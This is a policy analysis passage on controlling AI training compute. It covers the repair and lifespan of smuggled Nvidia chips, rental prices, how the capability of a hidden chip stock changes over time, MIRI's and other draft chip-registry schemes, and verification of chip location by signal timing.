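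However, China has a repair trade for these chips. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report from July, describes about a dozen small companies that fix H100s, A100s and other models. One had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it moved into AI chips in late 2024. It was fixing up to 500 AI chips a month, for $1,400 to $2,800 each, and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another could fix up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of a chip's original price. Their services included diagnosing and repairing circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts.

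The repair companies' customers evidently find it worthwhile to use restricted products without approved support, since a repair costs far less than a new chip. Nvidia called such use "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

Together, the two companies could repair up to 8,400 chips a year. CNAS's median for 2024 and Epoch AI's for 2025 add up to about 420,000 smuggled chips. If 9% of those chips develop a fault each year, the two companies could repair a little over a fifth of the roughly 38,000 faulty chips. If 3% do, they could repair two-thirds. The other ten or so companies add an unknown amount of capacity, though all of them also repair A100s that China bought legally before the ban. Many faults need only a reboot. If repairs saved half of the chips that would otherwise be lost, a 9% annual loss would become 4.5%, and the stock would take 15 years to halve instead of seven.

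Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. At that rate, 20% to 50% of chips would need repair each year, a much higher share than in Meta's logs. People in the repair business mostly see broken chips, so they may overestimate the failure rate. But some of China's H100s and A100s had been running around the clock for years, and the sources said failures were increasing.

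Repairs also depend on spare parts. When Titan's cards began to fail, Nvidia no longer made that model, and the operators could replace only about half of them even with the manufacturer's help. Under an agreement that controlled all new production, the owner of a hidden cluster would eventually have to take parts from its own failed chips.

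## Prices and performance trends: how soon old chips stop mattering

People call a chip obsolete when it no longer earns enough to pay for its electricity, when it is too slow to help train a leading model, or when it can no longer be used for anything dangerous. These can happen many years apart. Most published evidence is about how long a chip keeps earning money, which matters to cloud companies and their investors. Those enforcing limits on training need to know how long it could be used to break the rules.

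### What old chips rent for

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, describes the market for used AI chips as thin, with prices that rise in shortages and fall in gluts. Many more companies rent chips out than sell them, so rental prices are better evidence of what a chip is worth.

The price of renting an H100 peaked at over $8 an hour. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, reported that it had since fallen 70%, to around $2.50. The centre also cited lower H100 pricing from the data firm Silicon Data, which put the hourly rent on 17 December 2025 at $2.10 for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100.

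Rents rose again in 2026. The trading platform Ornn recorded a 22% increase for the H100 in a single month, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that advertised rents in mid-October were much higher than those in actual transactions. The most recent prices, for 28 November, are in *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

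| Date | H100 rent per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | over $8 | Princeton CITP's figure |
| 17 December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Transactions at AI cloud companies |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |
| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied price |

The two October figures are 79 cents apart, so small changes between rows mean very little, but the broad pattern is clearer. An H100 now rents for roughly 40% more than a year ago and over 60% less than at the peak.

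Long contracts also suggest that demand for old chips is strong. CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November 2026 that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, as Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports. (Kress was describing the best case, and Nvidia has an obvious interest in old chips holding their value.)

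Chips eventually lose their value. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) groups the advertised prices of 75 providers by the age of the chip. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for models from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for older models fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The big clouds retired three of Nvidia's earlier chips while they still worked: the K80 after about seven years, the V100 after about eight and the P100 after about nine (Zeoli, 2026, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*).

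### The depreciation dispute

A company that buys a chip spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. In Rajgopal's example, a $40,000 chip with a four-year life costs $10,000 a year. If the company assumes eight years instead, the annual cost halves and reported profits rise, although the chip and the price paid for it are the same.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the largest technology companies of understating depreciation by assuming that their chips last five or six years, when Nvidia was releasing a new generation roughly every year. He estimated that the understatement would total $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, responded on an earnings call that month that all the Nvidia chips in use, including the older Hopper and Ampere generations, were "fully utilized" (Rev's *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference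 Call*).

Nvidia also argued that chips move to less demanding work as they age, so there would always be buyers for used ones. Princeton CITP doubted there would be enough buyers, because Nvidia was selling over $115 billion of data-centre hardware a year, far more than the usual second-hand market could absorb. Buyers of used H100s would also need power, cooling, networking and people to run them, and the companies that have all these are mostly the ones that would be selling. Princeton CITP concluded that rents had already fallen to running costs plus a small margin. It expected H100s in data centres short of power to become "untenable at any rental price" once Blackwell chips were plentiful.

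So far this prediction has been wrong. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, nearly as much as Princeton CITP's figure for a whole year, but H100 rents still rose because demand had grown even faster than supply. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many AI models, was handling 35 times as many tokens a week as a year earlier, according to Kress. Companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips rented H100s instead.

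Princeton CITP also cited a figure that Blackwell chips were about 25 times as efficient as H100s. Renters don't seem to find the difference nearly that large. On 28 November, a Blackwell B200 cost $9.52 an hour, 3.2 times as much as an H100. If it did close to 25 times as much useful work, few people would pay nearly a third of its price for an H100.

Burry could still be right about the accounts. Rajgopal points out that a company may have spread the cost of its chips incorrectly, or made a bad investment, even if the old chips still work. Rents could also fall again if supply catches up. But neither outcome would do much to limit a hidden cluster, because the dispute is about how much an old chip earns, and even Princeton CITP expected old chips to find buyers.

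### Why a hidden owner would keep them running

Electricity is a small part of the cost of renting a chip. An H100 uses about 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the power of its chips. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for each H100 therefore costs 14 cents an hour, which was 7% of the rent in December 2025 and is 5% now. Most of the running costs that Princeton CITP had in mind must therefore be for other things, such as buildings, staff and networks.

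A cloud company may still have good reason to retire an H100 that earns well over what its electricity costs. If the data centre has no spare power, every old chip takes up power that a new one could use. A B200 earns 3.2 times as much as an H100 but draws far less than 3.2 times the power, so the company makes more money by replacing its H100s with B200s, if it can get them.

The owner of a smuggled or undeclared cluster often can't get newer chips. A government under export controls, or a group hiding from inspectors, has to compare keeping its old chips with having none at all. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* cites a *Financial Times* report that black-market prices in China for restricted Nvidia chips more than doubled between January and June 2026. Such prices give buyers a strong reason to keep the chips they already own.

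Such an owner may also want a result that no customer would pay for, so the rent the chips could earn hardly matters. The owner still has to pay for electricity, but a run of 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed limit, would use only $39,000 worth (about 278,000 H100-hours at 14 cents an hour). Chips that needed ten times as much electricity per operation would raise the cost to $390,000, which is still trivial for a government and affordable for many companies. A run of 10^27 FLOP on H100s would use $39 million worth.

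A cluster of old chips is harder to hide from inspectors than a cluster of new ones with the same computing power, because it needs more electricity and cooling. Old chips also lose software support. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its main programming software in August 2025, eight years after the chip came out. Older versions of the software still work, but the chips' owner may have to adapt newer programs to them.

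### How fast a fixed stock is diluted

A chip that is worth running may still be too slow to help train a leading model. Nearly every year the world adds more computing power than it had before, so a stock that stays the same size soon becomes a small part of the total. Its share can be calculated as follows:

share = starting share × ((1 − annual loss) ÷ annual growth of the world total)^years

Suppose a stock of chips starts with 3% of the world's AI computing power, about the share that smuggled chips in China had at the end of 2025. It loses 9% of its chips a year, the rate implied by Meta's Llama 3 log, while the world total grows 3.3 times a year, the average since 2022. After two years its share is 3% × (0.91 ÷ 3.3)^2, or 0.23%. Almost all of the fall comes from growth in the world total, since the share would drop to 0.28% even if no chips failed.

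The growth rate therefore matters much more than the failure rate, and growth has slowed. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. With that and some lower rates, the same stock would have these shares:

| World total | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.3 times a year | 0.8% | 0.23% | 0.005% |
| Grows 2.5 times a year | 1.1% | 0.40% | 0.02% |
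| Grows 1.5 times a year | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| Stays constant, with new chips replacing failed ones | 2.7% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Receives no new chips | 3% | 3% | 3% |

In the last row the share doesn't fall at all, because everyone's chips wear out at the same rate.

The calculation also assumes that nobody adds to the stock. Without new smuggling, the 660,000 H100e that had reached China by the end of 2025 would have shrunk to about 600,000 by now, or 1.3% of a world total of 45 million. If smugglers brought in as much in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates for 2025, the share would be 2.4%. A nonproliferation regime can therefore count on dilution only if it stops the smuggling.

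How soon a stock of chips becomes too weak to train a leading model also depends on its size. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100e, about the size that satellites can find, would need 19 months to match one of them. If the compute used in the largest runs grows as fast as chip sales, by 2.5 times a year, the same cluster would need 12 years to match the largest run of 2027.

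The whole smuggled stock would stay competitive for longer if somebody could gather and connect it. It could match a 2025 training run in nine days, but it would need a little over two months to match the leading run of 2027 and almost four years to match that of 2030. These times assume that everyone trains equally efficiently, so an owner who didn't know the leading developers' latest methods would fall behind sooner.

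### Better methods on the same chips

Dilution makes a stock of chips less dangerous only if the worry is that its owner will overtake the leading developers. Whether the owner can reach a fixed capability, such as designing a weapon, depends on how much computation that takes, and this amount keeps falling as researchers find better training methods.

Two changes then work against each other. Failures reduce the number of chips, while better methods let each remaining chip achieve more:

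effective stock = starting stock × ((1 − annual loss) × annual gain in efficiency)^years

With a 9% annual loss, methods have to improve by only about 10% a year for the stock to become more capable. With a 20% loss, the worst rate in the previous section's table, they would have to improve by 25%.

The threefold annual progress that MIRI assumes is far above this, and MIRI thinks the true rate may be much faster. For the 660,000 H100e, the difference between a threefold and a tenfold rate is enormous:

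| Annual gain in efficiency | Effective stock after two years |
|---|---|
| None | 550,000 H100e |
| 1.5 times | 1.2 million |
| 3 times | 4.9 million |
| 10 times | 55 million |

After two years at the threefold rate, the smuggled chips could do what Google's stock of about 5 million H100e could have done with 2025 methods, and at the tenfold rate they could do more than all the world's chips could have done with those methods. Meanwhile, their share of the world's computing power would have fallen from about 3% to about 0.2% or 0.4%. The smuggled chips can do more even as their share falls because anyone with chips can use better methods, including people with few chips.

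The threefold and tenfold rows may be too high for a hidden cluster. A gain measured on a very large run may be smaller on a small one. Some new methods rely on features that old chips lack, such as 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, which neither the A100 nor the H100 supports. Leading companies also don't publish everything they discover, so an isolated project could be a year or more behind.

*What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) describes a note by the research firm Alpine Macro, according to which software improvements have made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Over the five years since the A100 came out, that works out to 15% to 25% a year. This is much slower than threefold a year, but it comes from better use of the same hardware, and better training methods add further savings. The software gain alone would make up for a 9% annual loss.

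Recent prices suggest faster progress in running models. Kress said that the price of a token had fallen by almost 60% since May 2026. Rents for most chips rose in the same period, so cheaper chips can't explain the fall. Better software and more efficient models probably explain part of it. The rest could come from thinner profit margins, a shift to smaller models, and newer chips, which produce more tokens for the same rent. At this rate, the price would fall about sixfold in a year, but that is too high an estimate of what better methods add to an old chip.

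Progress could also make scattered chips more useful for training, which normally needs fast connections between chips. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training methods needing less communication would let forbidden runs spread over many sites and even use consumer hardware. Yardeni Research, an investment adviser quoted by Ma, describes networks that already link unused chips in homes, offices, universities and cryptocurrency mines. These networks are slower than a single cluster, and Yardeni could not establish how many chips they connect.

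### What this does to a threshold

A limit written in FLOP goes out of date as methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an agreement would have to lower its limit over time to keep covering the same capabilities. At the threefold annual rate, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^26 after two years and to 4 × 10^24 after five.

Inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in a year takes 32,000 H100e, and satellites can probably find a site of that size if nobody is concealing it. After 13 months of threefold annual progress, 10,000 H100e, about the smallest cluster satellites can find, would be enough to reach the same capability in a year. After two years, 3,500 would be enough. If progress were tenfold per year, the required cluster would shrink to 10,000 H100e in six months.

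The looser proposed agreements are therefore enforceable by satellite for only about a year, unless progress slows. Better intelligence work or complete sales records could extend this period. A limit that starts well below the dangerous level would also give inspectors more time, but they would have to look for small clusters from the first day.

### The effect of a freeze

An agreement could stop the production of AI chips, stop research into better methods, or do both. The effects on a hidden stock that nobody can add to are quite different:

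| Chip production | Research | Hidden stock's share of world computing power | What the hidden stock can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | Continues | Falls quickly | Grows |
| Continues | Stops | Falls quickly | Shrinks as chips fail |
| Stops | Continues | Stays about the same | Grows |
| Stops | Stops | Stays about the same | Shrinks as chips fail |

The last column depends only on research. Halting chip production keeps new chips from leaking into the hidden stock, and it probably slows research a little because researchers need chips for their experiments. But it doesn't make the existing hidden chips less capable, and it stops them from becoming less important as a shrinking share of all chips. Stopping production while research continues is the worst combination for a regime that can't find the old chips.

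Scher and colleagues propose something close to the second row. They would ban research into better training methods but, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, would halt chip production only at factories that inspectors can't track. The members' share of the world's computing power would keep growing, but they couldn't use it to train more powerful models. Dilution would then do little to keep them ahead, because a hidden project would be trying to catch up with models that were no longer improving.

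A halt in production would also give owners more reason to keep old chips. When new chips were scarce in 2026, H100 rental prices rose. If no new chips were available, hardly anyone would scrap a working chip as long as people still wanted to run existing models.

The case for a full freeze is that the hidden stock can only get weaker. That depends on chips failing fairly quickly, and the failure rate of 9% a year may be far too high. Zeoli cites replacement records from Delta, the supercomputer at the University of Illinois, where technicians replaced six cards, equivalent to 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. The H100 rate isn't very reliable because it comes from only two cards in 146 days, in a professionally run centre. But if it is right, 92% of the chips would still work after ten years, and waiting for them to wear out would be pointless.

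A freeze also has to stop nearly all progress, including progress made in secret. Even if a research ban slowed progress so much that a year's gains at the threefold rate took ten years, methods would still improve by about 12% a year, slightly more than enough to make up for a 9% loss of chips. With the Delta figures, even 1% a year would be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question of how much a research ban could slow progress to future work.

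Even a perfect freeze only preserves the situation that exists on the day it starts. If the hidden chips can already train or run something dangerous with known methods, the regime has to find them or wait for them to fail. The regime would work best if it started while dangerous capabilities were still well beyond what the hidden chips could train or run.

An agreement that lets its members keep advancing assumes instead that being far ahead protects them. This is plausible for some threats. A country with a hundred times as much computing power as an attacker using old chips could use better models to find and fix flaws in its software before the attacker exploited them. The assumption is much less plausible for a threat that has no good defence, such as a new disease that spreads before anyone can make a vaccine. In that case the members' research would bring the danger closer, because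 their discoveries would eventually reach people with hidden chips.

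## Draft agreements: plans to register and gather existing chips

A regime can't count on old chips wearing out or becoming obsolete, so researchers have drafted plans for finding and monitoring them. The plans start with a chip registry, a record of each chip's identity, owner and location. Registering new chips looks fairly easy, but it is much harder to register the millions that companies have already bought, moved, resold or thrown away.

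### How a registry follows one chip

An article in the magazine Asterisk points out that registries already exist for cars, stock shares and nuclear material. A registry of chips would work in five steps:

1. Identification. Makers already give each AI chip a unique number that is relatively hard to remove. Scher and Thiergart think a determined state could get round ordinary serial numbers, and suggest a secret key inside the chip or a physical quirk of the silicon that nobody can copy.
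2. First entry. The owner reports the chip's number, type and location.
3. Transfer. The owner updates the record when the chip moves or changes hands. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would require 14 days' notice and official approval, and inspectors could watch the move.
4. Inspection. Inspectors pick numbers at random from the registry and ask the owner to produce those chips.
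5. Destruction. Under the MIRI draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Owners couldn't salvage its parts without permission, which would keep declared chips from becoming spares for hidden ones.

Inspectors don't need to see every chip. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a formula for how many they have to check:

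chips to check = log(1 − chance of detection) ÷ log(1 − missing chips ÷ listed chips)

Suppose a government lists 5 million chips but has secretly moved 10,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who check about 1,150 listed chips at random have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. If 100,000 are missing, 114 checks are enough for the same chance. Just 32 H100s are enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, but if only 32 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 360,000.

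Baker also estimated that in a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than exist now, inspectors looking for 10,000 to 100,000 missing chips would need between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year. By Baker's rough estimate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, examines about 140,000 items a year. So the amount of sampling is probably not a serious obstacle, at least for violations of that size.

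An owner can try to cheat when inspectors sample chips, for example by claiming that every chip they ask for left the day before. To prevent this, Baker proposes requiring data centres to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives. An owner can also show inspectors a fake. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the allegation in the Supermicro case that smugglers put manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers to replace real ones already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the machines work and to check the labels for tampering. They also suggest ordering owners at short notice to send particular chips back, which nobody yet does to enforce export controls.

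Even an honest sample covers only the chips on the list. If a company never registered a warehouse full of H100s, inspectors would never select those chips, and the company could pass every check of the chips it declared. This is a serious problem for chips sold before the registry existed, but a minor one if the registry has tracked every chip since it left the factory.

### New chips and old ones

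Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so inspectors could list new chips as they come off the line. MIRI's draft would have inspectors follow each chip through packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. It would halt production at any factory where they couldn't do this. Baker adds ways to catch a factory that under-reports its output: instruments on the machines, checks on the materials it buys, and inspection of what leaves the site.

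Records of chips already sold are spread across many more companies. Some buyers deal directly with Nvidia, others with server makers or resellers. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors, but these supply many small resellers around the world. They think following the full paper trail of every chip "would simply not be feasible", and people can forge the papers. The US government's export records give quantities and declared users, but they add up everything ever shipped and don't show what is in a building today. Only data centres with a special "validated end user" status have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

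Scher and Thiergart consider physical inspection technically feasible now but expect the first inventory to be quite difficult because, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked existing chips centrally. They still rate a registry as highly feasible within a year, assuming worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but say they have low confidence in most of their ratings. They expect only that new laws and the small number of chip makers could help locate "a significant fraction" of existing chips. If that fraction were 80%, several million H100e would remain outside the registry.

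They wanted governments to start before any agreement, for example by closely tracking H100 resales throughout 2025. The longer resales go unrecorded, the more of them somebody will have to reconstruct later.

Baker's scheme shows most clearly what a registry loses by starting late. It is modelled on IAEA accounting for nuclear material, in which states declare what they have and where, and inspectors check those declarations. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against the use of many chips at an undeclared location. At least two would detect secret production or removal from a declared site, before the chips reach that location. At least two more would detect the chips after they arrive, and informants provide another.

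The layers that catch chips on their way to undeclared locations assume, as Baker states in a footnote, that any chip at such a location was either made in secret or moved there from a declared one. This is true of chips made after the registry opens. But an H100 that a smuggler sold in 2024 was never at a declared location, so inspectors could not catch it leaving one. They would have to find it where it is now, using satellites, purchase records for data-centre equipment, inspections of suspicious sites, and informants.

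The IAEA has been much weaker at finding undeclared facilities than at monitoring declared ones. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the agency's full safeguards, but the agency repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. It has investigated such facilities in four states, and in three of them it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies.

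### The American registration proposal

A single government could start a registry without waiting for a treaty. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), a report for the research group Convergence Analysis, examines how the United States might do it. Makers would register each high-end chip, and owners would report each transfer.

Having chipmakers register the chips looked simple because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market. Most other designers rent out access to their chips instead of selling them, so the government would have to deal with only two or three companies.

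Requiring organisations to report transfers would be much harder legally. The United States already makes American organisations report transfers of some military technology, but Cheng found no precedent for enforcing such a requirement on transfers between two foreign organisations. The government would have to greatly expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, and then threaten to cut off companies that didn't comply. Cheng also expected allies to object to American surveillance of their trade.

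This obstacle affects the transfers that matter most. Gigabyte could trace its Blackwell servers as far as a customer in Malaysia, but the record of what happened next, outside the United States, is missing. An international agreement would largely solve the legal problem, because each member could impose the duty on its own companies.

Money was the other difficulty. A president could order the Bureau of Industry and Security to set up the registry, but generally couldn't increase the bureau's funding without Congress. In 2026 Avellar and Grunewald still described the bureau as short of resources, and thought even the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 wouldn't fully close the gap.

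More recent American proposals are narrower. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) describes a proposed requirement to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security when advanced AI chips are exported, which would not cover chips already abroad. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. It was still going through Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

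### MIRI's rules and timetable

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 has the most complete plan for existing chips. Its Article V gives each member 120 days to find every cluster above the limit of 16 H100e, list its chips, and bring them into declared facilities. The list must include the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers where available, and connections to each other. Members would update it at least every 90 days.

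Governments could gather the chips without owning them. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100e could generally stay where they are, under inspection. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. They expect that finding the large data centres would take days or weeks, but that moving chips could take longer because governments might first have to build more space.

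An appendix sets out a working timetable for finding the clusters, starting with the largest. The last column gives the time that the smallest cluster in each group would need to reach 10^24 FLOP:

| Cluster size (H100e) | Found by | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years |

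On the first day, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. Over the next nine days they would question server sellers and data-centre builders, and inspect sites with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters. Later they would turn to start-ups and research organisations. The early dates depend on governments preparing in advance, and Scher and colleagues want governments to be monitoring every cluster above 1,000 H100e before the agreement starts.

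The deadlines are close to the times in the last column, but larger clusters in each group take less time. A cluster of 90 H100e needs about 130 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so it could do this five times within the two years.

The timetable also contradicts Article V, which allows 120 days to locate every cluster, while the appendix allows two years. Under the appendix, owners also report their clusters by day 100, so perhaps the authorities are meant to spend the rest of the two years looking for unreported ones. But Article V makes the state responsible for locating every cluster, so a government that followed the appendix exactly could be in breach from day 121. If honest members routinely miss the deadline, a missed deadline is very weak evidence of cheating.

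A later legal deadline for small clusters would fix this. Scher and colleagues discuss staged deadlines as an alternative but worry that these would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

### Which tools work at which size

Scher and colleagues rate the usefulness of each search tool for clusters of different sizes. They do this separately for a government searching its own territory and for foreign verifiers checking that government's work. These are the sizes, in H100e, at which they call a tool very useful:

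| Tool | Domestic search | Foreign verification |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | 16 and up | 16 and up |
| Sales and supply records | 1,000 and up | 16 and up |
| Inspections | 100 and up | 100 and up |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 and up | – |
| Satellites and aircraft | 10,000 and up | 10,000 and up |
| Electricity monitoring | – | 10,000 and up |
| Black-market monitoring | 16 to 100 | 16 to 10,000 |
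| Sting operations | 16 to 100 | – |
| Storage and compensation for owners | 16 to 100 | – |
| Whistleblowers | – | 16 and up |

(A dash means that they rate the tool as somewhat useful at best.)

These ratings are untested judgements, and two look generous. Mandatory reports are rated very useful to foreign verifiers at every size above the limit, but the reports come through the government the verifiers don't trust. Sales records also get the top rating for foreign verifiers at every size, although the plan says the verifiers might see only samples. Reports and records are good for catching contradictions. But if a government keeps a small cluster out of both, foreign verifiers mostly have to rely on whistleblowers and the black market.

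The tools for large clusters are better, and this is why Scher and colleagues expect to find most of the chips early but most of the clusters late. A few very large data centres hold most of the world's AI chips. As an invented example, suppose that a country has 10 clusters of 100,000 H100e, 100 clusters of 2,000, and 1,000 clusters of 50:

| Deadline | Share of computing power found | Share of clusters found |
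|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 80% | 1% |
| Day 10 | 96% | 10% |
| Year 2 | 100% | 100% |

After ten days, the search looks nearly complete when measured by computing power, but 1,000 clusters are still missing, each big enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in under eight months.

MIRI's own curves have a similar shape. They come from a statistical distribution fitted to data on AI supercomputers. Such data can describe the clusters that researchers know about, but they are poor evidence for how many clusters are deliberately hidden.

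### What a 95% inventory would miss

If a registry covered 95% of the 20 million H100e that makers had sold by the end of 2025, it would still miss a million H100e. That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips ever smuggled into China, 660,000 H100e. Scher and colleagues themselves put the number of smuggled H100s at 100,000 to 1 million, so even at the top of their range, a registry could miss every smuggled chip and still be 95% complete.

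The same percentages leave more chips outside as the stock grows. By the end of 2026 it should be about 45 million H100e:

| Share of stock recorded | Missing from 20 million | Missing from 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 million | 4.5 million |
| 95% | 1 million | 2.25 million |
| 99% | 200,000 | 450,000 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 45,000 |

Most of these chips would probably have failed, be sitting in storerooms, or be missing because of clerical errors. But a large number of chips missing for innocent reasons can hide a smaller number in secret clusters.

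Broken chips make this worse. If 3% of 20 million H100e failed in a year, 600,000 would drop out of use, and at 9%, 1.8 million would. MIRI's destruction certificates would cover chips scrapped after the registry opens, but not those scrapped earlier. A government hiding 100,000 H100e could claim it scrapped them in 2025, and inspectors would struggle to disprove it.

The lower the training limit, the more complete the registry has to be. If the chips missing from the registry total less than 32,000 H100e, they can't reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP within a year. For a stock of 20 million H100e, that means recording more than 99.8%. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the registry would have to include all but 32 H100e. No inventory will be that accurate, so a regime with the lower limit has to rely on the missing chips being scattered, or on someone reporting the people who gather them.

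*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which builds on MIRI's draft, acknowledges that checks on how chips are used depend on how much of the total stock they cover, but it leaves coverage to other work. This is a large gap, because one of the checks it considers would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually all the relevant clusters.

### Objections and replies

A state that doesn't join has no duty to register anything. Scher and colleagues argue that the United States and China together could persuade nearly every other state to join, partly because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to anyone else. If sanctions failed to stop a state from pursuing superintelligence, the draft would allow sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes. The offer of new chips is a good way to persuade a country that has few, but a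 state with a large stock can refuse it and keep what it has, so members could only pressure that state or use force.

Some buyers in member states will also never declare their chips. To find them, Scher and colleagues propose that investigators compare declarations with sales records, interview the technicians who install cooling systems, and pose as black-market traders. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and confidentiality agreements couldn't stop people from reporting violations. These methods could plausibly catch a company with hundreds of employees, but they seem less likely to catch a dozen people with 64 chips.

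The draft is even looser about chips outside clusters above the limit. Members would make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone combines them, but owners wouldn't have to register them. Scher and colleagues don't expect many such chips to remain unaccounted for once the clusters are registered. That's a guess, and though it may be true of honest owners, anyone assembling a secret cluster would have good reason to buy in small lots.

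Companies and armed forces may object that a register reveals how much computing power they have and where it is. Baker replies that states have accepted more sensitive disclosures. Nearly all of them have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker thinks protecting the contents of the chips is harder, because it requires inspection methods that don't expose data or software.

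MIRI's draft includes provisions to protect commercial and state secrets, and allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. But it requires the agreement's technical body to pass everything it receives to the US and Chinese governments, without filtering. An American company's entries would be safe from its competitors only if the Chinese government kept them secret, and the same goes for a Chinese company and the US government.

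Scher and colleagues included that rule because they expect the two governments to distrust each other and the technical body. Each government would run its own verification, using the shared data and its own intelligence agencies. The plan also includes smaller steps before the full agreement, such as a confidential annual exchange of data-centre locations and capacities. That would give each side time to compare the other's figures with its own intelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that gathering chips may not give enough assurance if a government deliberately undermines the search on its own territory.

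For that case the draft provides challenge inspections, in which a member has 24 hours to open a suspected site. Each one needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. A veto would be suspicious, and the other side could respond with sanctions or worse, but it still wouldn't know whether the building held any chips. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, which is few for a search that might involve hundreds of ordinary-looking buildings.

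## Technical assessments: can chips be located or restricted after sale?

Checking a registry entry normally requires inspecting the chip in person. Location verification checks it over a network by timing a signal's round trip to the chip. This could make a registry much harder to cheat, but most chips already outside control lack the necessary software, and their owners have no reason to install it.

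### How timed signals locate a chip

The check needs a trusted server in a known place, often called a landmark. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back, and the server checks the signature and notes the time. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond (ms). Since the signal has to go both ways, this gives an upper limit on the distance:

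maximum distance in km = round-trip time in ms × 150

Suppose a registry lists a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore, and the chip's reply to the landmark arrives after 6 ms. The chip must then be within 900 km of Singapore. It can't be in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 ms.

| Reply arrives after | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance through ordinary optical fibre |
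|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 6 ms | 900 km | 600 km |
| 13 ms | 1,950 km | 1,300 km |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km |

Light travels about a third slower in fibre than in a vacuum, but a cautious verifier would use the middle column because radio links can be faster than fibre.

An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one in Kuala Lumpur. A chip that really is in Kuala Lumpur may still fail to prove it, because a busy network or an indirect cable route can slow its reply. If the reply took 30 ms, the chip could just as well be in most of China as in Malaysia, and the verifier would have to try again or use a closer landmark.

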